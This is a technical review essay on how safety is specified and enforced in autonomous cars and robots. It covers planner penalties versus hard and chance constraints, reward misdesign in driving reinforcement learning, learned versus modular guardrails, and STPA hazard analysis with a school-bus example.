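A synthesis algorithm usually has to consider everything a pedestrian might do. If the pedestrian can stand in a doorway forever, no controller can guarantee that the robot delivers its parcel. The team might assume that people eventually move out of the way. The specification becomes "if people move, the robot delivers", which is also true if people never move. A controller could satisfy it by parking the robot where it blocks the pedestrian in. To rule this out, the team needs another requirement, such as always leaving people a way past.

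No engineer can guarantee what pedestrians will do. Uber's design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk. A written contract would have had to list the assumption that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks, and a reviewer might have questioned it. But listing the assumption would not by itself have prepared the software for the woman in Tempe.

Perception causes a similar difficulty. Chen and colleagues assume perfect sensing and an exact model of the vehicle, and name both as problems for future work. A learned detector can't be guaranteed to find every obstacle, so a contract may need to state a probability instead. Suppose a safe encounter depends on three assumptions, about the map, the grip and the pedestrian, and each fails in at most one encounter in 1,000. The combined guarantee then covers at least 99.7% of encounters, even if the failures share a cause. But this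 calculation requires a reliable estimate of how often each assumption fails in the conditions where the robot will work.

A guarantee may also fail to carry over to a learned controller. *Robust, High-Rate Trajectory Tracking on Insect-Scale Soft-Actuated Aerial Robots* trains a neural network on simulated demonstrations from a tube-based controller and adds examples based on the tube to make the network more robust. The proof applies only to the original controller, so designers need separate evidence that the network keeps the robot inside the tube.

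Worst-case margins can also leave a robot unable to use tight spaces. A delivery robot 0.6 m wide needs a corridor 2.2 m wide to leave 0.8 m on each side. Even allowing only for the 0.3 m tracking error, it needs 1.2 m and can't pass through a 0.9 m door. At 0.6 m/s on dry ground, though, the error bound falls to 7.5 cm, so the robot needs only 0.75 m. *Dynamic Tube MPC for Nonlinear Systems* (2019) uses a similar idea, choosing the tube's size together with the path so that the margin can shrink where obstacles are close together. A contract that gives a single error bound for all speeds wouldn't allow the margin to shrink when the robot slows down.

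What happens in tests is often far from the worst case. In Chen and colleagues' simulation with the growing bound, the position error stayed below 0.45 m, although even the smallest bound was 1.11 m. The extra space may still be needed, because one simulation may not have included the worst possible disturbances.

Recent work tries to base the margins on measurements. *From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) calibrates a tube from data and uses it to tighten the planner's constraints. In a physics simulator, a quadrotor stayed inside its tube and avoided an obstacle.

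Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Zonotopic Reachability Analysis for Trajectory Tracking on Lie Groups*, tested a tube on a real quadrotor. Their method represents possible errors with zonotopes, shapes that a computer can rotate, stretch and add together without enlarging them unnecessarily. Every error measured in the drone's attitude (its tilt and heading) during the flights was inside the tube. The tube was tighter than the bound from an older method based on ellipsoids. With larger disturbances and the same controller settings, only the new method found a valid bound.

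This flight result covers only attitude. To keep a drone away from a wall, the planner also needs a bound on its position.

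## Can safety be built into the planner or the learned policy?

A contract can set the margin a planner must keep, but the planner will keep it only if its developers build the margin into how it chooses between plans. They can penalize violations, forbid them, limit their probability, or rank avoiding them above every other concern. These options lead to different driving when the safer plan takes longer.

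### Why a penalty is not a constraint

Suppose a planner assigns a penalty of 1 to each second of delay and 1,000 to a collision. A manoeuvre that saves one second but adds a collision risk of 0.0005 has an expected collision penalty of 0.5, so the planner chooses it. It would accept any added risk below 0.001 to save that second. A car that took the 0.0005 risk 20 times a day would have a collision about every 100 days.

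A higher collision penalty makes the planner more careful, but the planner still accepts more risk to save time. With a penalty of 1,000,000 per collision and 1 per second, it accepts an added collision risk of up to one in a million to save a second and up to 60 in a million to save a minute.

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined published reward functions for reinforcement learning. For nine of them, they could compare a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher total reward.

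They also calculated how often a car could crash before staying parked earned more. If *p* is the probability of completing a trip, the two choices are equal when

*G*(parked) = *pG*(success) + (1 − *p*)*G*(crash).

Here *G* is the total reward. Suppose a completed 10 km trip earns 100, a parked car earns 0 and a crash halfway earns −900. Then *p* is 0.9, so the reward function favours driving over parking as long as there is less than one crash for every nine completed trips, or about one every 95 km. To require 500,000 km between crashes, the designers would have to set the crash reward at about −5,000,000.

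Even under the strictest of the nine functions, a policy would have been acceptable if it crashed at 2,000 times the roughly estimated rate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. The survey covers academic work up to 2021, so it does not show what companies use.

Designers have a practical reason to keep the crash penalty low. An untrained policy crashes so often that a realistic penalty can teach it never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. All eight teams that described their methods had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the policy drove well enough. This produces a penalty that suits training, but the level of risk it implies may be far from what the public would accept.

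Safety standards don't set the penalty for a collision either. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no definition of safety that designers could turn into a reward in ISO 26262 or in SOTIF, a standard for hazards that arise without a component failing. Some designers scale the penalty with the speed of the collision, so that braking at least reduces the penalty when the policy can no longer avoid a collision.

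### Hard limits, risk limits and rankings

Suppose a car comes up behind a parked van and has three options.

| Option | Time | Collision risk | Expected cost at 1,000 per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the van to leave | 20 s | 1 in 1,000,000 | 20.001 |
| Pass slowly | 8 s | 1 in 100,000 | 8.01 |
| Pass quickly | 7 s | 1 in 2,000 | 7.5 |

With the penalty, the planner passes quickly. If the penalty were 10,000 per collision, the planner would pass slowly, but elsewhere it would still accept an added collision risk of 1 in 2,000 to save more than five seconds.

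A hard constraint could forbid any plan that crosses the predicted path of another road user. If the most likely prediction is that nobody will step out from behind the van, all three options satisfy the constraint and the planner again passes quickly. If the constraint instead forbids any risk, no option satisfies it. Hard constraints therefore work best for conditions that the planner can check with near certainty, such as the car's turning limit or the position of a wall.

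A planner with hard constraints also needs a solver that finds a valid plan in time. At Five AI, Hawasly and colleagues first solve a simplified version of the problem, in which linear formulas approximate the car's motion. Starting from that solution, the solver completes the full problem faster and more reliably. The simplified version can also include traffic rules written in a temporal logic, but solving it takes extra time, so the company developed its PILOT network.

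To allow for uncertainty, engineers can use a chance constraint, which limits the probability of a violation:

P(collision) ≤ *ε*.

If *ε* is 1 in 50,000, the planner must reject the quick pass, however much time it saves, and pass slowly instead. The limit must be set for a specific period. One in a million per trip is strict, but one in a million for every 0.1 seconds would allow a collision about every 28 hours of driving. The planner's estimate of the collision probability must also be accurate. In Tempe, the software at one point predicted that the woman would travel along the next lane, so a planner relying on that prediction would have calculated a low risk.

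Engineers can rank a planner's rules instead of giving each violation a penalty weight. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that the self-driving company nuTonomy used in its cars. A rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score, with zero for full compliance. The score for speeding might be the time spent above 45 km/h, and the score for harm might be the kinetic energy transferred to people's bodies. A rulebook ranks the rules. If the ranking is complete, the planner compares two outcomes on the highest rule and uses a lower rule only to break a tie. Engineers can leave some rules unranked where the order doesn't matter.

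With this method, a car may cross a double line to avoid an obstacle, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about lines. If every option breaks a rule, the planner chooses the one with the least serious violation, whereas a planner with hard constraints would find no valid plan.

In one experiment, Censi and colleagues gave the planner data on two imaginary vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 m ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed 12.9 m to stop and could not avoid hitting one of them. With a single rule against collisions, the planner steered the car into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to slow down. When a rule against at-fault collisions ranked higher, the planner kept the car in its lane, where the impact would be faster. Censi and colleagues argue that national or global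 regulations should set such priorities after public debate, rather than leaving them to engineers.

### When safety first means never moving

A ranking can go wrong if its top rule scores the probability of a collision. Waiting behind the van is ten times safer than passing slowly, so the planner waits for as long as the van stays there. The same rule would keep the car from starting the trip, because staying parked at home is safer than driving. Two options almost never have exactly the same risk, so the planner almost never reaches the lower rules, including the one that rewards progress.

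The examples by Censi and colleagues mostly avoid this problem because they score whether a given trajectory collides. Many trajectories don't, so they tie at zero and the planner can choose among them by comfort or progress. To keep those ties when the score is a probability *p*, engineers can add a threshold:

*r* = max(0, *p* − *ε*).

The rulebook's clearance rule has the same form. It gives a positive score only when the car passes within a set distance of a stationary vehicle. With *ε* at 1 in 50,000, waiting and passing slowly both score zero, so the planner passes slowly to save 12 seconds. If fog raised the risk of every option above *ε*, the planner would choose the least risky one.

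Below the threshold, though, the planner treats all risks as equal. It would accept a risk just under 1 in 50,000 to save a hundredth of a second. Engineers can correct this by adding a small risk penalty to a lower-priority rule. The penalty then affects choices only among plans that stay below the threshold.

### Ending every plan in a recoverable state

These methods cover only the part of the future that the planner considers, so a plan can be free of collisions and still end where one is unavoidable. Model predictive control can prevent this with a terminal condition. At each update, a planner that looks *N* steps ahead solves

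minimise Σ *ℓ*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), subject to *x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ, *u*ₖ), *x*ₖ ∈ *X*, *u*ₖ ∈ *U* and *x*(*N*) ∈ *X*(end).

Here *ℓ* is the cost of a step, *X* is the safe set and *U* contains the commands that the vehicle can carry out. The last condition is the terminal condition. Engineers choose *X*(end) inside the safe set so that, from every state in *X*(end), some available command keeps the vehicle there.

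In the braking example, the terminal condition is *d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*). Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s and the planner looks one second ahead in steps of 0.1 seconds. At 20 m from the obstacle, the vehicle may plan to hold its speed for the whole second, because it would end 10 m away, which is exactly its stopping distance. At 19 m, the plan must finish with 0.1 seconds of full braking, which leaves the vehicle 9.025 m away at 9.5 m/s and just able to stop. As the vehicle gets closer, braking takes up more of the plan. At 10 m, the whole plan is braking, so the vehicle starts to brake.

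The condition also ensures that the next update has a valid plan, a property control engineers call recursive feasibility. The planner can take the nine remaining steps of the old plan and add one step of braking, which keeps the end of the plan in the recoverable set. If the solver runs out of time, the vehicle can follow the old plan to its end and then brake.

The terminal condition affects how fast the vehicle can travel. A rule that every plan must end at rest would be simpler to check, but with a one-second horizon and brakes that deliver 5 m/s², it would limit the vehicle to 5 m/s. The stopping condition allows higher speeds because the vehicle may finish braking after the plan ends.

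The argument assumes an accurate model and a stationary obstacle. Tube-based control can allow for limited errors in the vehicle's motion. But if a pedestrian steps into the road, the old plan may no longer be safe, so the terminal condition has to include assumptions about other road users.

### Limiting the average cost of a learned policy

A learned policy usually outputs a command directly, without solving a new optimisation problem at every step. Its developers can therefore impose a limit during training. In constrained reinforcement learning, the policy must

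maximise E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*r*ₜ], subject to E[Σ *γ*ᵗ*c*ₜ] ≤ *C*.

E is the average over many runs, *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t*, *c*ₜ is the safety cost and *C* is the limit. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight.

A common training method adds a penalty equal to *λ* times the safety cost. The software raises *λ* while the average cost exceeds the limit *C* and lowers it when the average is below *C*. Developers therefore choose the acceptable average cost and don't have to set *λ* by hand.

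A limit on average cost doesn't cap the cost of a single run. Suppose the cost is the number of seconds a car spends too close to another vehicle, with no discounting, and the average is limited to 0.1 seconds per run. A policy meets this limit if it is too close for 0.1 seconds in every run, or if it is too close for ten seconds in one run out of 100 and never in the others. If the cost is instead 1 for a collision, a limit of 0.01 allows an average of one collision per 100 runs.

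Discounting can make late collisions count for very little. With a discount factor *γ* of 0.99 and ten steps a second, a collision 50 seconds into a run counts for less than 1% of a collision at the start. The policy can then lower its measured cost by delaying a collision instead of avoiding it.

Setting the limit on average cost to zero would exclude collisions in principle, because costs can't be negative. But developers can only estimate the average from a finite number of runs, so they can't confirm that it is zero. Training may also fail to make violations rare, as happened with the four-legged robots whose policy was trained under such a limit.

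### Steering an end-to-end model towards safer plans

Many end-to-end driving models learn by imitating recorded trips, so they have no explicit safety limit unless their developers add one. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that "end-to-end" now covers many models that produce maps or lists of objects along the way, as long as their training centres on the final driving plan. Developers can use these intermediate outputs to add safety terms to the training or to check a finished plan.

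*DriveSafer* does both. Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, started with DiffusionDrive, a model that refines a few typical trajectories into a plan using camera and lidar data. During training they added three penalties to the original training objective:

*L* = *L*(base) + *λ*₁*L*(road) + *λ*₂*L*(collision) + *λ*₃*L*(comfort).

The road term penalises positions outside the drivable area, and the comfort term penalises sudden changes in motion. The collision term applies when a planned position is within a set distance of another road user, and it grows as the gap shrinks. Sural and Rajkumar describe these terms as safety constraints, but mathematically they are penalties, so training can accept a higher penalty in exchange for closer imitation of the recorded driver.

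When the model is driving, *DriveSafer* also creates alternatives to the model's preferred plan. It varies the heading and speed by 5%, shifts the path sideways by less than a metre and adds the model's second and third choices. It then scores the candidates against a map and the predicted positions of other road users, and selects the safest. This step can replace a bad plan with a better one, but it can't produce a safe plan if every candidate is unsafe.

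Sural and Rajkumar tested the system on 12,146 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded traffic. A plan scores zero if the car would hit another road user, leave the drivable area or go in a very different direction from the one intended. They call these cases catastrophic failures.

| Measure | DiffusionDrive | DriveSafer |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic failures | 653 | 340 |
| Left the drivable area | 448 | 154 |
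| Collision score (higher is better) | 98.2 | 98.3 |
| Time-to-collision score (higher is better) | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Progress score (higher is better) | 82.2 | 84.4 |

*DriveSafer* cut catastrophic failures by 48%, but almost all the improvement came from keeping the car on the road. Leaving the drivable area always gives a score of zero, so those cases can be subtracted from the total. The remaining failures fell only from 205 to 186, about 9%. *DriveSafer* also checks its plans against the map, and Sural and Rajkumar credit this for some of the improvement. The result therefore supports giving the planner map information more clearly than it supports safety training. It also depends on the car knowing its position accurately enough to use the map.

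The recorded road users could not react to the car, and nobody has tested the system on a real vehicle. Guan and colleagues list assuring safety during driving as an open problem for the field, and they caution that results from one kind of benchmark may not carry over to another. Still, *DriveSafer* made more progress than DiffusionDrive and failed less often, so choosing a safer plan need not make the car slower.

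### Correcting the commands of a frozen model

Another approach leaves the trained model unchanged. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) adds a guard to TransFuser v6 (TFv6), a network that predicts a path and a speed from camera, lidar and radar data. The guard limits the throttle, brake and steering using five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and fast turns. Like the safety filters described earlier, it sends the command closest to the original that satisfies every rule.

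The obstacle rule considers only objects close to the network's planned path, which avoids needless braking for cars parked at the kerb. It uses the network's object detections, but it can also respond to a solid object that radar detects and the network has not recognised.

For a red light, the basic limit on the command *u* is

*u* ≤ (√(2*ad*) − *v*)/*v*₀,

where *u* runs from −1 for full braking to 1 for full throttle, *d* is the distance to the stop line and *v*₀ sets how strongly the guard reacts. At 10 m/s and 10 m from the line, with *a* at 5 m/s², the limit is zero, so the car may coast. The control barrier function in the braking example would require full braking at that point. The guard therefore relies on the buffer included in *d* and on real brakes that are stronger than *a*. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe its corrections as safe by construction if perception is right,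 but the formula alone doesn't prove that.

The guard was tested in the CARLA simulator on Fail2Drive, a benchmark that stages each hazard once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones. The familiar and unfamiliar sets have 100 routes each, and each system drove every route three times.

| Measure | TFv6 | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, familiar scenes | 93.3% | 92.3% |
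| Success rate, unfamiliar scenes | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Collisions with pedestrians, per route | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collisions with fixed objects, per route | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collisions with vehicles, per route | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Routes with driving that was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The collision and speed figures are for unfamiliar scenes. The guard roughly halved collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects. Vehicle collisions fell by less, about four runs in 300, which could be due to chance. The figures for TFv6 alone come from a public leaderboard, while Patiño Idarraga and colleagues ran the guarded version themselves, so some of the difference may come from the separate runs.

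However, the guard also increased timeouts by 5 to 8 percentage points, because it can slow the car but can't plan a path around an obstacle. When the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the guard stopped the car and the run timed out. On another benchmark, where the scenes were familiar, the guard lowered the success rate from 99.0% to 94.8%.

The benchmark's main driving score hardly changed in the unfamiliar scenes, rising from 79.5 to 80.0. The score drops for both collisions and stalled routes, so a drop in one can offset a rise in the other. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues argue that benchmarks should put collisions and cautious stops in separate categories, which would be closer to ranking the two outcomes than to penalizing them.

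### The case for learned safety

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes how a driving model could learn to be safer than the people it imitates. The model first copies good human driving. Developers then look for rare situations it handles badly, create more of them in simulation, and use reinforcement learning to reward safer choices. The paper cites version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, released in 2024, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network.

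A model trained this way could change lanes early or slow down before a blind corner, while a guard on the final command can only react to the plan it receives. Training can also cover situations for which nobody has written a rule.

But reinforcement learning depends on its reward, so designers must again decide how heavily to penalize a collision. Nebot and Berrio Perez acknowledge that reward design and simulation accuracy limit how well the improvements carry over to real roads. They report strong early results from Tesla's robotaxi pilot in Austin, but those results can't show how safe the network would be alone, because the cars carried a safety driver in the passenger seat and remote staff could monitor them.

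*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (Janssen, Braat and colleagues, 2026) gives the learned approach some support, although the simulation study was designed to show the value of adding a second planner. It used TransFuser++, a forerunner of TFv6, for ordinary driving. Another program estimated the risk along its planned path from other vehicles' positions and from traffic rules, such as giving way to an ambulance. If the risk passed a threshold, a predictive controller took over. The tests covered 160 scenes in which another vehicle ran a red light.

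| System | Hit the other vehicle | Hit a tree or fence |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser++ alone | 48 | 0 |
| TransFuser++ with the second planner | 5 | 7 |
| TFv6 alone | 8 | 0 |

The second planner prevented most collisions with the other vehicle, but it caused seven new ones by planning turns that the car could not follow. With the second planner, the older network had 12 collisions in total, which was no better than the newer network alone. So in these scenes, switching to the newer network helped about as much as adding the second planner.

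Janssen and colleagues did not test TFv6 with the second planner. The Fail2Drive results suggest that even the newer network can benefit from a guard, at least in unfamiliar scenes. The second planner also penalized risk but set no limit on it. It received some exact data from the simulator and ran slower than real time, so its results don't show what a verified backup could achieve on the road.

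### The case for separate guardrails

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that training alone will never be enough to make robots safe if they use foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. Such a model might recognise objects, turn a spoken request into a plan or output the robot's movements directly.

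These robots can cause harm without hitting anything. For example, a robot could place a soft toy on a hot stove while obeying every limit on speed and force. Kim and colleagues therefore distinguish physical safety from the safety of a decision in its context. They add a third kind based on whether people find the robot's behaviour predictable and trustworthy.

Their main objection to learned safety is that a mistaken model's commands reach the motors unchecked. Training data contain few catastrophic failures, and the robot will meet situations unlike those in the data. They propose a monitor that checks perception, plans and commands, followed by two gates. The decision gate can reject a plan or prompt the user for clarification. The action gate can change or block a movement, and every command must pass through it to reach the motors.

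The argument is convincing for physical limits. If a robot must never exceed a certain force, a simple check on the final command can enforce that limit whatever the model has learned. The argument is weaker for decisions that depend on context, because the decision gate may itself need a foundation model to recognise that an object is hot or that a request is ambiguous. Kim and colleagues admit that two such models may share training data and make the same mistakes. Their examples show how separate guardrails could help, but they report no experiment comparing these guardrails with a model trained for safety. Calling separate guardrails "necessary" is therefore too strong for the full range of safety they describe.

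They also want developers to design the guardrails together with the rest of the robot. Suppose a household robot is carrying a hot pan when a child walks towards its path. A gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might reject the plan and leave the robot holding the pan. In a joint design, the monitor would respond to the hazard by defining an area around the child for the action gate to enforce, with a radius of perhaps 1 m instead of the usual 0.3 m. The robot could then slow down, take another route and put the pan somewhere farther away.

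Joint design makes it harder to keep the guardrail independent. Kim and colleagues want the guardrail to share no parameters or training objectives with the model, and as little training data as possible. But they also want the model to learn which actions the gates will reject, and a model trained that way may come to rely on the gates. Developers can reduce this conflict by giving the model and the guardrail the same constraints, such as the 1 m area around the child, while the action gate still checks each movement using its own measurements.

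The two gates also work at different speeds. If the decision gate takes one second to check a plan, a robot moving at 1.2 m/s travels 1.2 m during the check, more than the distance it is supposed to keep from the child. Kim and colleagues suggest that the action gate should restrict the robot's movements until the decision gate finishes. A planner that accounted for the delay could slow the robot before requesting the check.

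## How can hazards shape the design before the architecture is fixed?

Before a planner and its guardrails can share constraints, somebody has to work out what those constraints should be through hazard analysis. Traditional methods need a detailed design to examine, and by the time one exists, changing an interface may mean changing every program that uses it. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method associated with Nancy Leveson at MIT, can start from a sketch of who controls what.

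Traditional methods mostly look for components that could fail, while STPA also looks for accidents in which every component works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. When the landing legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, as engineers could have expected. The software requirements didn't mention these signals, so the software treated them as a landing and shut down the engines 40 m above the surface.

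### From losses to constraints

The method has four steps, illustrated here with a hypothetical driverless car that meets a stopped school bus. The car can ask a remote operator for help when its software's confidence is low.

The team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, then the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst conditions. "Brake failure" doesn't qualify because it is a cause of a hazard, and "a child runs into the road" doesn't because the designers can't control the child. Leveson and Thomas recommend a list of no more than about seven to ten hazards. The team then reverses each hazard to get a safety constraint.

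| Hazard | Loss | Safety constraint |
|---|---|---|
| The car passes a school bus while students are getting on or off | Death or injury | The car must stay short of the bus until boarding has ended |
| The car comes too close to a person | Death or injury | The car must always be able to stop before it reaches a person |
| The car blocks a bus that is ready to leave | Delay | The car must leave the bus room to pull out |

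Two of these constraints conflict if the car has stopped in the bus's path. The team has traced each constraint to a loss, so it can settle the conflict before anyone writes software. An injured child is worse than a late bus, so the car stays where it is. A conflict of this kind led to one of Waymo's recalls.

Leveson and Thomas also write constraints for cases where the hazard has already occurred. If the car is beside the bus when the red lights come on, it must detect this and avoid anyone stepping into the road. A rule that only requires stopping behind the bus would not cover this case.

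### What each part has to know

In the second step, the team draws a control structure, a diagram in which commands run downwards and feedback runs upwards. The remote operator is at the top, followed by decision making, the trajectory planner, the controller and the car. Perception supplies much of the feedback.

The team then asks what each part is responsible for, what information it needs to do its job, and which data could provide it. In Leveson and Thomas's aircraft example, a brake control unit that must pulse the brakes in a skid has to detect the skid, so it needs data such as wheel speeds.

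| Part | Responsibility | What it has to know | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote operator | Help when the software is unsure | What is happening around the bus now | Live video and its delay |
| Decision making | Order a stop and maintain it until boarding has ended | Whether the bus's signals are on, off or hidden | The state of the lights and stop arm, and when perception last saw them |
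| Trajectory planner | Stop the car short of the bus | Where the bus is and whether a stop order is in force | The bus's position, the available braking rate and the stop order |

Drawing the diagram can immediately reveal a flaw. If the operator's reply can release the car from its stop, the operator is controlling the car. A still image and a yes-or-no question would give the operator too little feedback to control it safely.

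### Unsafe commands and their causes

The third step is to look for ways each command could lead to a hazard. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) lists four types of unsafe control action. The table applies them to the stop order.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing | Decision making gives no stop order although the bus's red lights are flashing |
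| Given when it causes a hazard | The order stops the car beside the bus, where students have to walk around it |
| Wrong time or order | The order arrives when the car has 12 m left to stop but needs 15.3 m |
| Wrong duration | The order ends because a passing lorry hides the stop arm |

The fourth step is to explain how these could happen. A stop order might end too soon because the lorry hides the signal, perception drops it, and decision making treats a missing signal as one that is off. The rule about leaving room for buses might override the order. The operator might reply using old information. If the video arrives one second late and the operator takes three seconds to reply, the reply is based on the road as it was four seconds earlier. A child walking at 1.5 m/s covers 6 m in that time, almost the width of two lanes.

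The car could also roll forward while the stop order is still in force if the controller misses a deadline and the software sets the brake command to zero. Leveson and Thomas include such cases, in which a safe command isn't carried out, among the scenarios to look for.

### What the analysis asks of each layer

Perception has to report whether the signals are on, off or unknown, and when it last observed them. Under the error budget worked out earlier, the car needs 15.3 m to stop from 10 m/s. If it must stop 6 m short of the bus, perception has to read the signals from at least 21.3 m away. At 20 m/s, that distance rises to 60.8 m. If the camera can read the signals only from within 40 m, the car must approach every school bus at no more than about 15.5 m/s. The team can then choose between a better camera and a lower approach speed while both are still possible.

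Decision making has to treat an "unknown" signal state as "on". It may end the stop order only when perception has detected that the signals are off and has detected nobody in the crossing area. The duty to make room for a bus can't end the order.

The planner has to keep the car out of the crossing area while the order is in force. Once the order ends, the planner still has to allow for a child hidden by the front of the bus. If someone could step out 2 m ahead, and the car brakes at 5 m/s² after a 0.2-second delay, it can move off at no more than about 3.6 m/s.

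The remote operator can give advice, but a reply alone can't release the car. When a reply arrives, the car checks the signals and the crossing area again. If no reply arrives, it stays stopped. The car will therefore sometimes wait unnecessarily, for example behind a bus that has broken down with its stop arm out. The team needs a way to resolve such cases, perhaps by sending someone to the scene.

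A team could instead add one rule to the planner: "if a school bus ahead has its signals on, stop." The rule is correct, and a car might obey it in every test, but it works only if perception can read the signals in time. It also doesn't specify when the stop should end or whether another rule or an operator can end it.

STPA has limits even in this small example. Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure doesn't usually capture physical proximity or geometry, so the diagram wouldn't show that the bus can hide a child, and someone has to think of that separately. STPA also doesn't estimate how often the camera will misread a stop arm.

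### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the same accident scenarios and many more, often involving software or components that hadn't failed. In some comparisons, they say, the analysts didn't know the system had already had an accident, and only STPA found the cause. They also report that STPA took much less time and money.

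The tests with an undisclosed accident are the most persuasive, because the analysts couldn't work backwards from a known result. But these claims come from people who developed and teach the method, and the handbook cites only presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops to support them. A longer list of scenarios isn't necessarily better, since one analyst might count a hidden stop arm as a single scenario while another counts rain, glare and a passing lorry separately. A fairer test would give independent teams the same system and the same number of hours, then compare their findings with the failures that later occurred.

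Older methods are likely to miss some problems. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers work out what happens when each component fails. This should find a broken camera, but it isn't designed to find two working rules that conflict. A preliminary hazard analysis can also list causes too general to help a designer much. Fleming and Leveson describe one for an air traffic system that listed "human error" and "design flaw, coding error, software OS problem" as possible causes.

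Leveson and her colleagues have come to recommend STPA earlier in the design process. In 2015, Fleming and Leveson wrote that it suited more mature designs. For early concepts, they proposed a related method that builds a control structure from a written description of how the future system will operate. By 2018, Leveson and Thomas were recommending that teams start STPA before making their main design decisions, with as little as one controller, one command and one process to control. Leveson's *Safety Analysis in Early Concept Development and Requirements Generation* also uses STPA in the concept phase to produce requirements that help shape the architecture.

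### Are most safety decisions made early?

Supporters of early analysis often cite an estimate that developers make most safety-related decisions near the start of a project. *An Introduction to System Safety* (Leveson, 2013) puts the share at 70 to 90% for concept development, requirements and architectural design together, but gives no source. Fleming and Leveson put it at 70 to 80% for early concept development alone and attribute the estimate to the defence community. A chart in the same paper gives 80% and credits Frola and Miller (1984), as do the slides for *Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015).

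The estimate therefore goes back at least four decades, and its range and the stages it covers have varied. No version includes a count of decisions or a rule for deciding which ones affect safety. Choosing a sensor and setting a braking threshold are each one decision, but they may have very different effects on risk. A figure from 1984 also can't account for cars whose makers keep changing the software after release. The estimate is best treated as experienced engineers' judgement.

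The argument for early analysis doesn't depend on the percentage. Fleming and Leveson argue that safety seems expensive because teams often consider it after making the main design decisions, when the remaining options are extra equipment or large margins. In the school-bus example, a team that learned about the camera's 40 m limit after building the car would have to replace the camera or accept the lower speed.

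### Tracing one requirement to a working robot

*Safe-ROS* (Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis, 2025) follows a single safety requirement from a hazard analysis to a robot, and the requirement's wording changes along the way. The robot, a four-wheeled AgileX Scout Mini, carries out inspections in a simulated nuclear waste store. Unverified navigation software plans its route, and a separate supervisor can stop the robot.

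| Stage | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Original requirement | Keep a safe distance from obstacles |
| Requirement for the supervisor | Stop immediately when the robot detects an obstacle within 5 cm |
| Logical formula | Whenever the robot is too close, it eventually stops |
| Property proved | Whenever the supervisor believes the robot is too close, it eventually believes the robot has stopped |

"Immediately" became "eventually" because the verification tool can't represent explicit time limits, so a robot that hit a wall and then stopped would satisfy the formula. The proof also concerns the supervisor's beliefs, which are entries in its program's memory. Because the program records that the robot has stopped as soon as it issues the stop command, without checking whether the wheels are still turning, the proof covers the supervisor's decision but not the robot's motion.

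Benjumea and colleagues also verified a model of the program that passes speed commands to the wheels. They proved that it outputs zero speed whenever a stop request is active and otherwise passes on the navigation software's command unchanged. The robot itself runs a Python version of this program, which the proof doesn't cover directly. On the robot, normal driving resumes when no new stop signals arrive, but in the model a stop lasts until a message cancels it. This difference matters because an order that ends too soon is one of the four types of unsafe control action.

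The 5 cm threshold doesn't depend on speed. If the robot could brake at 5 m/s² with no delay, it could stop within 5 cm only if it were moving at about 0.7 m/s or less. A 0.1-second delay would lower that limit to just under 0.4 m/s.

In simulation, the supervisor stopped the robot so often that Benjumea and colleagues had to adjust the navigation software, and even then the supervisor intervened several times. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and the robot stopped every time, though they don't report how many trials they ran. The supervisor shared its lidar and computer with the navigation software, so one fault could have disabled both. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify perception, message delays, the actuators or the safety of the whole system. They also note that stopping may leave the robot somewhere dangerous.

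They concede that a simple hardware cut-off could do the supervisor's current job. Their approach would be more useful for behaviour that a cut-off can't provide, such as guiding the robot back to a door. Its main benefit so far is traceability, because a reviewer can see exactly where the word "immediately" dropped out.

### What the standards cover

*Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) explains how the two main car safety standards divide hazards. ISO 26262 covers those caused by faults in electrical and electronic components, such as a dead camera in the school-bus example. ISO 21448 covers those that arise without a fault, because the specification or a component's performance is inadequate, as when a working camera can't read the bus's stop arm against a low sun.

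ISO 21448 calls the conditions that expose such weaknesses triggering conditions. Developers search for them repeatedly, then change the design or restrict where the vehicle may operate. They must also argue that the conditions they haven't found are unlikely enough to cause harm. Burton and McDermid object that the standard doesn't explain how to set a numerical limit for this remaining risk. The standard also focuses on technical limitations, but a company's staffing and a regulator's decisions can contribute to accidents too.

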